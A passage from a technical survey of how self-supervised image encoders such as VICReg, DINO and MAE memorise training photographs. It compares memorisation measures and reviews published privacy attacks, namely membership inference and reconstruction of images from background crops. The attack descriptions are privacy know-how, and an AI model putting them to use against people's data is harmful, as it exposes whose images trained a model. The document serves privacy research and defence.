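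They also rank photographs by the entropy of the ResNet's prediction minus the entropy of the labels of the encoder's neighbours. The difference is large when the neighbours mostly share a label and the ResNet's prediction is uncertain. Photographs in the middle of this ranking tend to be from easily confused classes, such as the black and gold garden spider and the European garden spider. A web in the background may reveal that the object is a spider, but the photograph can still count as memorised if the ResNet predicts the wrong species.

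This ranking is also only a rough guide because the two entropies have different maximums. A hundred neighbours can give an entropy of at most log 100, or about 4.6, while a prediction over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9, so a positive difference may partly reflect this gap.

### Less memorisation in the released models

The released VICReg and Barlow Twins models still memorised more than the released DINO model. All three memorised less than the versions trained on 300,000 photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues published the scores as bars without printed values, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

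The released models' lower scores seem to conflict with the earlier sweep by Meehan and colleagues, in which VICReg's score barely changed between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that a larger training set gives the released models a lower generalisation error. However, this error only sets an upper limit on the rate of déjà vu memorisation. In the earlier sweep, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank while the déjà vu score barely changed.

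If the released VICReg and Barlow Twins models followed the published recipes, they trained for 1,000 epochs, as the smaller runs did, so fewer repetitions of each photograph cannot explain the drop. They would also have trained for more steps, about 626,000 for all of ImageNet in batches of 2,048, compared with 293,000 for 300,000 photographs in batches of 1,024.

Limited capacity is a more plausible reason. The same network has to handle more than four times as many photographs, and beyond some number it may not have room to store a separate link for each. VICReg's score stayed flat up to 500,000 photographs, so that number would have to lie between 500,000 and 1.28 million. This explanation fits the finding that smaller networks memorise less, but nobody has tested VICReg with the same recipe across that range.

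The neighbours may also have changed the result. Unlike the encoders in the original test, a model trained on all of ImageNet has also trained on the photographs used for the vote, and may have learned to associate each one with its own background. It could then place a patch of water closer to public photographs with similar water, whatever bird they show, and further from black swans. Training on these photographs might equally group the swans more tightly and make the vote more accurate. Neither effect would depend on how well the encoder remembers the tested photograph.

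The layer tested may also differ. Bardes and colleagues released the VICReg models both with and without the projector. VICReg's backbone shows almost no déjà vu memorisation, so testing it without the projector could by itself lower the score. However, the released VICReg model still scored above DINO, which would be surprising if the test had used only the backbone. The backbone's size probably matters less, because Meehan and colleagues found similar scores for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

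The fixed reference classifier, by contrast, makes the drop more convincing. Its accuracy is the same in both comparisons, so any fall in the score over all photographs must come from the target. An encoder trained on more data should infer at least as many objects from correlations, which would, if anything, raise its score. Unless the layer or the neighbours caused the fall, the memorised share must have shrunk by at least as much as the score.

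Results for CLIP do not show the same pattern. Kokhlikyan and colleagues use a picture's caption to search for objects, and a language model that finds similar captions provides the reference. They count the pictures for which CLIP finds the objects more precisely than the reference, and subtract those for which it finds them less precisely. With the ten most likely objects, the difference was 7% of all pictures both for their own CLIP model, trained on 40 million image-caption pairs, and for a released one trained on about 15 million. The two models had different architectures, so this does not rule out an effect of training-set size.

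The lower scores of the released image encoders are probably real, but extra training data may not be the cause. A direct test would train one VICReg model on 300,000 photographs and another on all of ImageNet, using the same recipe, then compare the same layer in both. The validation photographs could serve as neighbours, since neither model would have trained on them. There are only 50 per class, so the vote would need about 50 neighbours instead of 100. Fifty is near the lower end of the range that worked for Meehan and colleagues.

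### No measurement found for DINOv2 or DINOv3

Searches in early December 2026 found no déjà vu score or other memorisation measurement for DINOv2 or DINOv3. The related work they found concerns CLIP. For example, *Captured by Captions* (2025) measures memorisation directly from CLIP's output vectors and points out that object-based tests ignore how the objects are arranged.

The DINO score therefore applies to a model from 2021, and there is little basis for extending it to DINOv2 or DINOv3. Both have additional loss terms, much larger networks and far more training images, any of which could change the score.

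The one-model test could be run on both models without training anything new, because their training data include ImageNet and the reference classifiers already exist. DINOv3's training repeats ImageNet pictures far more often than others, so a low score would suggest that the model memorises little of the rest of the collection either, but a high score might apply only to the repeated pictures.

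A ResNet trained on 300,000 background crops would also be a weak reference for an encoder trained on 1.7 billion pictures. DINOv3 may have learned from other photographs that a certain kind of mooring pole goes with gondolas, and the test would count this knowledge as memorisation. Running the same test on ImageNet's validation photographs would measure this error. If the encoder was not trained on them, a positive score comes from correlations the ResNet missed, and researchers could subtract it.

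If the ResNet is equally accurate on both sets of photographs, this subtraction cancels its contribution and leaves the encoder's accuracy on background crops from training photographs minus its accuracy on crops from new ones. We might then be able to measure an overall rate without a reference model, as long as we are confident that the validation photographs and their near-duplicates were absent from training.

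Outsiders can check a model for memorisation more easily when its training data are public. Siméoni and colleagues describe Franca, a recent encoder, as the best self-supervised model trained on open data, so it is a good candidate for this test.

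## Alignment-based measures, on which the methods score alike

VICReg scores well above DINO in the déjà vu tests, but the two score almost the same on SSLMem. This measure captures how much closer together a model places an image's views after training on that image. The paper that introduced SSLMem also reports its own déjà vu figures for both methods, and those are nearly equal too.

### Estimating SSLMem with two encoders

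Computing SSLMem exactly would take several training runs with and without each image. Wang and colleagues instead train two encoders, a target and a reference, and test thousands of images at once. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the two encoders share 40,000. The target also trains on 5,000 images of its own, called the candidates, and the reference trains on the remaining 5,000. On ImageNet, the encoders share 85,000 images and each again has 5,000 of its own, so each trains on 90,000 images, or about 7% of the dataset.

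The two models share most of their pictures so that a difference between them is easier to attribute to any one picture than it would be if they shared none, as in Meehan and colleagues' smaller runs. The exact overlap matters little above a certain point. SimCLR's score on CIFAR-10 was 0.325 with 70% of the pictures shared, 0.339 with 80% and 0.337 with 85%. The reference model gets 5,000 replacement pictures because an encoder trained on 10% less data aligned views less well in general, which would have raised every score.

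The score is then calculated as follows:

1. Pass random views of a picture through each model's backbone, without the projector, and scale the outputs to length 1.
2. For each model, measure the Euclidean distance between views, averaging over five random augmentations.
3. Subtract the target model's average distance from the reference model's.
4. Divide the result by the range of these differences, which is the largest minus the smallest.
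5. Average over the 5,000 candidates.

### DINO and VICReg almost tie

The table gives the scores and the paper's own déjà vu figures. Each is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Backbone | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, CIFAR-10 | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT | 0.307 | 0.271 | 27.36% | 21.30% |
| DINO | ViT | 0.334 | 0.309 | 25.52% | 20.08% |
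| DINO | ResNet-50 | 0.327 | 0.311 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 0.339 | 0.301 | Not reported | Not reported |
| VICReg | Not stated | 0.334 | 0.311 | 25.20% | 20.62% |

DINO and VICReg differ by 0.002 in their ImageNet scores, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.010 to 0.015), and by about half a percentage point in their déjà vu figures. But in Meehan and colleagues' ranking, VICReg scored 33.2 and DINO 14.5. Wang and colleagues did not test Barlow Twins or BYOL, the other methods at the extremes of that ranking.

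### Differences between the two experiments

The two studies trained and tested their encoders differently in almost every respect:

| | Meehan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layer tested | Projector output | Backbone output for SSLMem, not stated for déjà vu |
| Training length | 1,000 epochs | 300 epochs |
| Photographs per encoder | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| Backbone | ResNet-101 for both methods | ViT-Base for DINO, not stated for VICReg |
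| Optimiser | LARS for both methods | AdamW for DINO, SGD for VICReg |
| Reference model's accuracy | Subtracted | Apparently not subtracted from the déjà vu figures |

According to Wang and colleagues, the déjà vu test counts a photograph as memorised when the labels of the crop's nearest neighbours are highly consistent. This description omits the reference model, so their 20% probably includes many photographs whose object any encoder could infer from the background. The results for MAE also suggest this. MAE has the highest déjà vu figure and the lowest SSLMem score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation that masking creates between fragments of background and the object. If the correlation holds across many photographs, a reference model would learn it too, and subtracting that model's accuracy would remove the effect.

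The missing subtraction changes what the figures mean, but it probably isn't why the methods score alike. In the one-model test, Kokhlikyan and colleagues subtracted the same reference accuracy from every method's result, and VICReg still scored well above DINO.

The choice of layer is a better explanation. VICReg's déjà vu memorisation appears in the projector and is almost absent from the backbone. MAE has no projector of this kind, so a comparison that includes MAE would most naturally use the backbone for all three methods. VICReg's score would then consist mostly of correlations, if these were not subtracted. DINO and VICReg have backbones of similar quality in both studies, so they should pick up these correlations about equally well.

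Training length could also have narrowed the gap, because VICReg's déjà vu score was still low after 250 epochs, even at the projector. Meehan and colleagues give no figure for DINO at that stage, so the size of the gap after 300 epochs is uncertain.

The smaller training set is a less likely cause, because its size barely affected VICReg's déjà vu score in runs of 1,000 epochs. However, Wang and colleagues used both fewer images and fewer epochs, so their encoders processed 27 million images during training, counting repeats, compared with 300 million for the encoders Meehan and colleagues trained.

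There is little evidence that the architecture matters much. DINO's SSLMem score is almost the same with a transformer as with a ResNet-50. VICReg's déjà vu score does depend on the size of its backbone, but we can't estimate the effect without knowing which backbone Wang and colleagues used.

The accuracies in the SSLMem paper suggest that the data may have differed in another way. With a linear probe on ImageNet, DINO reached 68.2% and VICReg 69.1%, although each had trained on only 90,000 photographs. Meehan and colleagues' encoders reached about 55% after training on more than three times as many photographs for more than three times as long. SimCLR reached 66.1% in the SSLMem paper, only about three points below its original result with all of ImageNet. The accuracies are possibly this high because Wang and colleagues' photographs or linear probes covered fewer than 1,000 classes, which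 would also make objects easier to guess from their backgrounds.

The layer and the shorter training could together explain why the déjà vu figures are nearly equal. They don't fully explain the SSLMem scores, because the two measures give different results even for the backbone. Meehan and colleagues found markedly more déjà vu memorisation in SimCLR's backbone than in VICReg's, whereas their SSLMem scores are nearly equal, at 0.301 for SimCLR and 0.311 for VICReg.

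### What SSLMem responds to

One experiment suggests that SSLMem mostly reflects something other than links between objects and backgrounds. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with one type of augmentation at a time, and the score was 0.322 with crops alone and 0.319 with random noise alone. An encoder trained with noise always receives the whole picture, so it is never trained to match a patch of water to a swan. It can still learn to ignore noise particularly well in its training pictures, which SSLMem measures as memorisation.

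The two measures also rank supervised learning differently. The supervised model scored below DINO in Meehan and colleagues' ranking. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with labels on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and removed its last layer. The resulting model had an SSLMem score of 0.398, compared with 0.314 for DINO after the same number of epochs. When they stopped the supervised training after 10 epochs, the model had about the same accuracy as a longer DINO run, and both scored 0.327.

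Two methods can therefore have the same SSLMem score even if they store very different amounts of information about which object belongs with which background. So the nearly equal scores of DINO and VICReg do not show that the déjà vu ranking is wrong.

### Why dividing by the range hides differences

Wang and colleagues divide by the range to compare methods whose outputs differ in size and scale, but this can also remove the difference that the comparison is meant to measure.

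If one method's differences in distance run from −0.1 to 0.1 and the candidates average 0.06, the range is 0.2 and the score is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. If every difference is four times as large in a second method, the candidates average 0.24 and the range is 0.8, so the score is still 0.3. The two methods score the same even though training on a picture has four times the effect in the second.

The range also depends only on the two pictures with the largest and smallest differences. If one picture under the second method had a difference of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the range would grow to 1.2 and the score would fall to 0.2, so one strongly memorised picture would make the method appear to memorise less.

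The published scores vary little, as this problem would suggest. In the paper's tables, every encoder trained without privacy protection averages between about 0.25 and 0.40. Training DINO for 300 epochs instead of 100 raised its score on CIFAR-10 only from 0.314 to 0.327, whereas VICReg's déjà vu score tripled between 250 and 1,000 epochs. Enlarging SimCLR's backbone from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised its SSLMem score from 0.315 to 0.339. These changes are in the expected direction, so the score carries some information about how much an encoder memorises. However, a difference of a few hundredths could correspond to a large difference in the raw distances. Publishing the distances before the division would show whether it does.

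### Test images that score above zero

Wang and colleagues also calculated SSLMem for pictures outside the candidate set, using MAE on CIFAR-10:

| Pictures | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the target model trained on them | 0.307 |
| Only the reference model trained on them | −0.312 |
| Both models trained on them | −0.001 |
| Neither model trained on them | 0.100 |

The first three averages are as expected, but the last should be close to zero because the two models use the same training method and equally large random samples, so neither has a systematic advantage on a new picture. With 5,000 test pictures, the last average is far too large to be a chance result of which pictures Wang and colleagues chose.

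They note that both models trained on the shared pictures and neither trained on the test pictures. This could explain why scores vary more for the test pictures, but not why they favour the target model. The target model may have turned out better at aligning views in this run, but then the first two averages should also have shifted upwards, whereas they are almost exact opposites.

The unexplained 0.100 is about a third of the candidates' score. The paper doesn't report this figure for DINO or VICReg. An error of 0.100 for only one of these two methods would be 50 times the difference between their ImageNet scores.

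### LayerMem: memorisation layer by layer

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, adapted SSLMem to measure memorisation at each layer. For an image *x*, let $d_f(x)$ be the average distance between views under the target model and $d_g(x)$ the same distance under the reference model, both computed from the output of layer *l*. The score is

$$\text{LayerMem}(l)=\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\frac{d_g(x)-d_f(x)}{d_g(x)+d_f(x)},$$

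where $D'$ is a set of images that only the target model trained on. In the earlier example, the views of the swan photograph were 0.89 apart under the reference model and 0.28 apart under the target model, which gives 0.61/1.17 = 0.52. For the plain sky, with distances of 0.06 and 0.05, the result is 0.09. A score of 0.3 means that training on an image has reduced the distance between its views by a little under half.

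This normalisation uses only the image's own distances, so one outlier cannot change the scores of all the others. SimCLR and DINO still come out almost level. The scores below are for ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet:

| Layer | SimCLR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 27 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| 49 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

This agreement is not a fully independent check. At layer 49, the two methods' LayerMem scores are almost identical to their ImageNet SSLMem scores, 0.301 and 0.311. The LayerMem and SSLMem formulas differ, so there is no obvious reason for the scores to match. The two papers may have normalised their scores more similarly than the formulas suggest.

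The result is also consistent with the déjà vu ranking, in which SimCLR and DINO were only 4.5 points apart. The LayerMem experiments did not include VICReg or Barlow Twins, the two methods with high déjà vu scores.

DINO also scored about the same as MAE when both used a ViT-Base. At the last of the network's 12 blocks, the paper's main table gives 0.274 for MAE and 0.271 for DINO, while a fuller table in the appendix gives 0.271 and 0.275. The two tables rank the methods in opposite orders, so differences of this size mean little. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues stopped training early where necessary so that both encoders had a linear-probe accuracy of about 60%. In the SSLMem paper, DINO reached 68% and had a clearly higher SSLMem score than MAE. MAE's lower score there may therefore come from learning less in the same number of epochs, rather than from masking.

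Memorisation builds up gradually through a network's layers. In a small ResNet-9 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, LayerMem rose from 0.091 at the first layer to 0.308 at the eighth, with each layer adding about 0.03. For the 50 most memorised images it rose from 0.144 to 0.817, and for the 50 least memorised only from 0.003 to 0.073. In a small transformer trained with MAE, the fully connected layers added more memorisation than the attention layers, as researchers had previously found in language models.

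SimCLR's LayerMem score rose only slightly, from 0.311 at the end of the ResNet-9 backbone to 0.319 in the projector. This fits the déjà vu results for SimCLR, which were similar at the backbone and the projector. Calculating LayerMem for each layer of VICReg's projector would show whether it rises there as steeply as déjà vu memorisation does.

To check that LayerMem finds the right layers, Wang and colleagues replaced three layers of the ResNet-9 with the matching layers of a network trained on STL-10. Replacing the three layers that added most to LayerMem lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 69% to 37%, while replacing the three that added least lowered it to 59%. The layers that added most are important for accuracy, but this may be because of the general features they compute rather than what they store about individual images.

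### UnitMem: memorisation in single units

The same paper introduces UnitMem, which measures whether one unit of the network responds mainly to one training image. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer or a channel in a convolutional layer. For a unit *u*, let $\mu_u(x)$ be its average response to ten random views of image *x*. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other images, then

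$$\text{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit that responds at 0.9 to the swan photograph and averages 0.1 on the other images scores 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. If it averages 0.6 on the other images, it scores 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that only one image activates the unit at all.

Units with high scores occur throughout the network. In a test on 1,000 STL-10 pictures, the first layer had a highest score of 0.845 and an average of 0.366, and the eighth had a highest score of 0.905 and an average of 0.409. SimCLR and DINO had roughly the same number of high-scoring units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. DINO and MAE also had roughly the same number as each other in the last block of a transformer.

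UnitMem has no reference model, however, so it cannot distinguish a unit that has stored a photograph from one that detects a rare feature. If only one photograph in a collection shows a black swan, a general detector for black swans would score close to 1, even if the network had never trained on that photograph. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on vehicles only, nearly all of which have wheels. A wheel detector would score low on this set, but the highest score in the last layer was still 0.863. This rules out common features such as wheels as the explanation for the high score, but not rarer ones.

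Another of their checks suggests that a unit can have a high UnitMem score without memorisation. They fine-tuned single units of a SimSiam network on one test picture, which the network had not trained on, to see whether UnitMem would rise. The highest-scoring unit rose from 0.754 to 0.826. But this unit already responded most strongly to the test picture before the fine-tuning, so its score of 0.754 came from a picture it could not have memorised. Comparing UnitMem on training pictures and on new ones would show how much of a typical score comes from memorisation.

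### How supervised networks differ

Wang and colleagues also defined ClassMem to compare self-supervised and supervised networks. It uses a unit's average response to each class instead of to each image. They trained one ResNet-9 with SimCLR and another with labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and stopped the supervised training when the two had similar accuracy. In the SimCLR network, most units in every layer had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem. In the supervised network, this was only slightly true of the early layers, and most units in the later layers had a higher ClassMem.

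The SimCLR result on its own is weak evidence of memorisation. A unit's average response to a class cannot exceed its strongest response to a picture in that class, so UnitMem will usually be higher than ClassMem when both scores use the same responses. ClassMem can be clearly higher partly because its formula uses unaltered pictures, while UnitMem averages over altered views. Comparing the two networks is more informative, because Wang and colleagues measured both in the same way. The comparison suggests that training with labels makes the later layers respond similarly to pictures of one class, whereas SimCLR's loss keeps those pictures distinct.

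Later work by the same group extends the comparison to models that combine pictures with other data. *Captured by Captions* places CLIP between supervised and self-supervised networks, because its early layers respond to groups of pictures, as in supervised learning, and its later layers respond to single ones. In *MultiMem*, Wang and colleagues applied UnitMem to AudioCLIP, which also learns from sound, and found that its image encoder resembled a self-supervised network more closely than CLIP's did. Neither result settles how VICReg compares with DINO.

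### Which images the methods memorise

SSLMem is highest for atypical images. In Wang and colleagues' examples of handwritten digits, cars and ships, the highest-scoring pictures look unusual for their class. In the LayerMem experiments, pictures with high SSLMem scores also tended to activate the most selective units. Of the 26 highest-scoring units in the last layer of a ResNet-9, five responded most strongly to the same picture, which had the highest SSLMem score of the pictures involved.

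To see whether different methods memorise the same pictures, Wang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 CIFAR-10 candidates by SSLMem under each encoder and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of picture pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Encoders compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
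|---|---|---|
| DINO with a ViT and DINO with a ResNet | 0.258 | 63% |
| DINO and SimCLR, both with a ResNet | 0.255 | 63% |
| MAE and DINO, both with a ViT | 0.235 | 62% |
| MAE with a ViT and SimCLR with a ResNet | 0.207 | 60% |
| DINO and a supervised model, both with a ResNet | 0.091 | 55% |
| Supervised models after 10 and 100 epochs | 0.131 | 57% |

Memorisation rankings of images are more alike between two self-supervised models than between a self-supervised and a supervised one, and sharing an architecture or a training method makes them slightly more alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that different methods memorise a similar set of images, but the similarity is modest. The two closest rankings put 63% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The comparison does not include VICReg, so DINO and VICReg could have equal average scores and still memorise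 mostly different images.

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the weak agreement. In the LayerMem experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained SimCLR from different starting weights, and 90 of the 100 most memorised pictures in the last layer were the same. The choice of layer made a much larger difference. The seventh and eighth layers of the same ResNet-9 shared 94 of their 100 most memorised pictures, but the first and eighth shared only 16. A list of memorised pictures from the backbone may therefore be a poor guide to what a deep projector such as VICReg's has memorised.

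## Membership inference, reconstruction and the cost of protection

An attacker with access to a trained encoder can try to find out whether a complete image was used to train the encoder, or try to recover the rest of a training image from only part of it.

Membership alone can be sensitive. *EncoderMI* (Liu and Qu, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train an encoder on medical scans, where one hospital could check whether the others had contributed a given scan. The same test can also protect people, because a photographer could use it to check whether a company had trained on their pictures without permission.

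### Similar views as a sign of membership

EncoderMI relies on an encoder giving more similar vectors to views of a training image than to views of other images. The attacker makes several views of an image, passes them through the encoder and calculates the similarity between every pair of vectors, so ten views give 45 similarities.

The attacker also needs to know which similarities indicate membership. To learn this, they train a second encoder on half of another image collection. Since they know which half it trained on, they can train a small classifier to tell the two halves apart by their similarities. They then apply this classifier to the similarities from the encoder they want to attack.

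On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, EncoderMI correctly judged whether an image was in the training set for 88.7% to 96.5% of images. Its accuracy depended on whether the attacker knew the encoder's architecture, training method and kind of training data. Older attacks, designed for classifiers, did little better than guessing. Liu and Qu also report success against CLIP, using likely training images collected from Google and Flickr. That result is less certain because they could not confirm that CLIP had trained on those images.

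### The length of a single vector

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, found a signal of membership that needs no extra views of an image. In a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, training images had shorter vectors on average than other images. Their attack fits one bell curve to the vector lengths of 2,000 images known to be in the training set and another to those of 2,000 images known to be outside it. It then assigns a new image to the group whose curve is higher at that image's vector length.

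Suppose the lengths average 10 for training images and 12 for others, both with a standard deviation of 1. A vector of length 10.8 is then about 1.5 times as likely for a training image as for another image, so the attacker would guess that the encoder had trained on that image. With these distributions, the attacker would be right 84% of the time.

Sun and colleagues compared this attack with EncoderMI on three versions of MoCo, using a ResNet-50 each time. Guessing would give 50%.

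| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EncoderMI | 49.4% | 60.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vector length | 49.6% | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | EncoderMI | 51.2% | 62.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vector length | 49.6% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | EncoderMI | 50.7% | 58.3% | 96.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Vector length | 50.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |

Both attacks fail against MoCo v1 and almost always succeed against MoCo v3. The cause is unclear because v2 introduced stronger augmentation and a deeper projector, and v3 added another small network and takes its negatives from the current batch. The training was also extreme, with only 20,000 images and 2,000 epochs.

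Sun and colleagues tested the attack on official models by having it distinguish ImageNet photographs, which the models had trained on, from CIFAR-100 pictures, which they had not. It was right 68.8% of the time for MoCo v2 and 60.9% for MoCo v3. This comparison is flawed because CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and an encoder may give such small pictures vectors of a different length whether or not it has trained on them.

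Even a very accurate attack can produce mostly false alarms when few of the images checked were used in training. The tests used equal numbers of training images and other images. If someone instead checks 10,000 photographs, 100 of which a company trained on, and the attack misclassifies 1.8% of each group, it will correctly flag about 98 photographs and wrongly flag about 178.

Sun and colleagues did not test VICReg, Barlow Twins or DINO. The attack might work differently on VICReg, because VICReg's loss controls the scale of the projector's output, whereas MoCo's loss compares only the directions of vectors and leaves their lengths free to vary. SSLMem could not detect differences in vector length in any method, because it first scales every vector to length 1.

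### Contrastive, self-distilled and masked encoders

*A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called PartCrop on MoCo, DINO and MAE. The attacker does not need to know how the encoder was trained. PartCrop takes 128 crops from an image, each covering 8% to 20% of it, and compares each crop's vector with the encoder's vectors for all regions of the whole image. For training images, the similarity tends to be more concentrated in a few regions.

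PartCrop turns the similarities for each crop into probabilities and measures how far they are from several reference distributions, including the uniform one. With four regions, probabilities of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.43 from the uniform distribution, compared with 0.05 for (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A small network is then used to predict from these divergences whether the image was in the training set.

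| Encoder | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, ResNet-18 | EncoderMI | 60.8% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| MoCo, ResNet-18 | PartCrop | 78.8% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| DINO, small ViT | EncoderMI | 66.4% | 55.5% | 63.9% |
| DINO, small ViT | PartCrop | 59.1% | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| MAE, small ViT | EncoderMI | 53.2% | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| MAE, small ViT | PartCrop | 57.7% | 58.4% | 66.4% |

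The ranking of the methods by vulnerability depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, EncoderMI is more successful against DINO than against MoCo, but PartCrop is far more successful against MoCo. On Tiny-ImageNet, EncoderMI appears to fail almost completely against MAE, yet PartCrop identifies MAE's training images more often than either attack identifies DINO's. MoCo has a different backbone from the other two, so its results may partly reflect the architecture.

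These accuracies are close to upper limits, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows half of the training set. They are still well below the 88.7% or more that EncoderMI reached on Tiny-ImageNet in its original tests. Across the three studies, EncoderMI's accuracy on this dataset ranges from about 50% to 96.5%, so a figure from one study is a poor guide to how a method would fare under another training recipe. None of these comparisons includes VICReg or Barlow Twins.

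Masked encoders are also vulnerable to an attack based on reconstruction error. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) hide parts of an image and use the encoder to help reconstruct them. The error tends to be lower for training images. Joint-embedding methods do not train an encoder to reconstruct pixels, so this attack does not apply to them directly.

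### Rebuilding a picture from its background

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) listed reconstruction among the attacks on encoders that researchers should study. Meehan and colleagues later found a way to carry out reconstruction using a separate generative model.

Their procedure for a background crop has four steps:

1. Pass the crop through the encoder and projector.
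2. Find the five public photographs whose projector outputs are closest to the crop's.
3. Average the backbone outputs of those five photographs.
4. Give the average to RCDM, a generative model that turns backbone outputs into pictures.

Each encoder needs its own RCDM, trained only on the public photographs, so the private photograph influences the result only through the choice of five neighbours. The picture may show the right kind of dam in the right position, but its details come from the public photographs and the generative model. This is a weaker form of recovery than extracting the original pixels.

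Meehan and colleagues used this procedure on the photograph of a dam that SimCLR had linked to a patch of plain water. They chose such photographs by taking the ten whose guesses gained the most confidence from training on them. They did the same for the yellow garden spider. Of the ten photographs that both the target and the reference model recognised most confidently, seven had crops showing the zigzag pattern that these spiders weave into their webs. Nearly all the crops from the ten most memorised photographs showed only a blurred background, but using the target model still gave the right spider.

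The badger example, in which VICReg revealed the species and not just the class, comes from four photographs, two of each species. In a similar test with aircraft carriers, crops of sky and water revealed whether the photograph showed the ship from the side or the front.

These examples are weaker evidence than the dams because the researchers picked them by hand from the 40 most confident guesses in each class. Even without this selection, if each crop led to a single badger species chosen at random, all four would match one time in 16. Counting the correct species across all 40 photographs would show how often the encoder reveals such details.

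### A low score does not rule out recovery

SimCLR had a déjà vu score of only 10.0, yet the dam and spider reconstructions came from SimCLR encoders. The score is an average over thousands of photographs, so a method with a low score can still badly expose some of them.

Meehan and colleagues also present their reconstructions of dams from SimCLR's backbone as a warning about low-scoring backbones in general. However, VICReg's backbone scores far lower than SimCLR's, so the experiment doesn't show whether training images could be reconstructed from VICReg's backbone.

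### What the attacker must already have

Every attack requires some of the training image, which limits who can carry it out:

| Attack | Part of the image needed | Other requirements | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderMI | All of it | A similar encoder trained by the attacker | Whether it was in the training set |
| Vector length | All of it | Some known training images | Whether it was in the training set |
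| PartCrop | All of it | Vectors for each region, and known training images or a similar encoder | Whether it was in the training set |
| Label guessing | A background crop | Labelled public photographs | The object's class |
| Reconstruction | A background crop | Public photographs and a generative model | Roughly what the object looks like |

The two déjà vu attacks need a crop of the training image itself. A new photograph of the same scene would not be enough, at least for the attacks as Meehan and colleagues tested them. They acknowledge that an attacker can more easily guess a piece of text from a language model's training data than obtain the exact pixels of a training image.

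Someone could still have such a crop if, for example, a newspaper published a photograph with one person cut out and the original was in the training set. Meehan and colleagues mention the related risk that an encoder could link a person's face to their activity or location. They did not demonstrate this, because they trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces and avoided classes that often show people.

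An attacker's confident guesses are usually right, but without a reference model the attacker cannot tell whether a guess came from memorisation or from an ordinary correlation. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know what the photograph shows, but an auditor needs it to prove that a company used the photograph.

### Removing the most memorised images

One possible protection is to find the most memorised images and train again without them. Wang and colleagues tried this with MAE and compared the result with removing the same number of random images. The table gives the linear-probe accuracy of encoders trained on ImageNet photographs:

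| Images removed | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| 10,000 at random | 66.8% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| 10,000 most memorised | 64.3% | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| 20,000 at random | 62.9% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| 20,000 most memorised | 58.9% | 50.1% | 51.5% |

Removing the 10,000 most memorised images lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 points for removing random images. It also lowered accuracy more than random removal did on food and flowers, which the encoder had not specifically trained on. The effect was smaller after fine-tuning the whole network for segmentation. The overlap score fell from 45.4 to 43.8 without the 20,000 most memorised images and to 44.4 without 20,000 random ones. Depth estimation was also best with the full training set and worst without the most memorised images.

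One figure raises a question about which method the encoder in the first row used. Elsewhere, the same paper reports an ImageNet accuracy of 60.4% for MAE and 68.2% for DINO. The comparison between memorised and random images doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, but the method does matter.

The experiment shows that the most memorised images are valuable, but not that memorising them is. Removing a photograph of an unusual bird removes both the stored link between that bird and its background and everything the network could have learned from the photograph about feathers and beaks. Unusual images tend to have high SSLMem scores, and removing them makes the training set less varied.

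Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to limit memorisation while keeping every image. They changed the loss to

$$L_{\text{total}}=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SSL}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big],$$

which rewards the encoder for keeping two views of an image apart. As λ rose, both memorisation and accuracy fell. But this penalty works against alignment of every kind, including the general ability to recognise a swan in different colours or positions. It would probably lower accuracy even in an encoder that had memorised nothing.

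### Training with differential privacy

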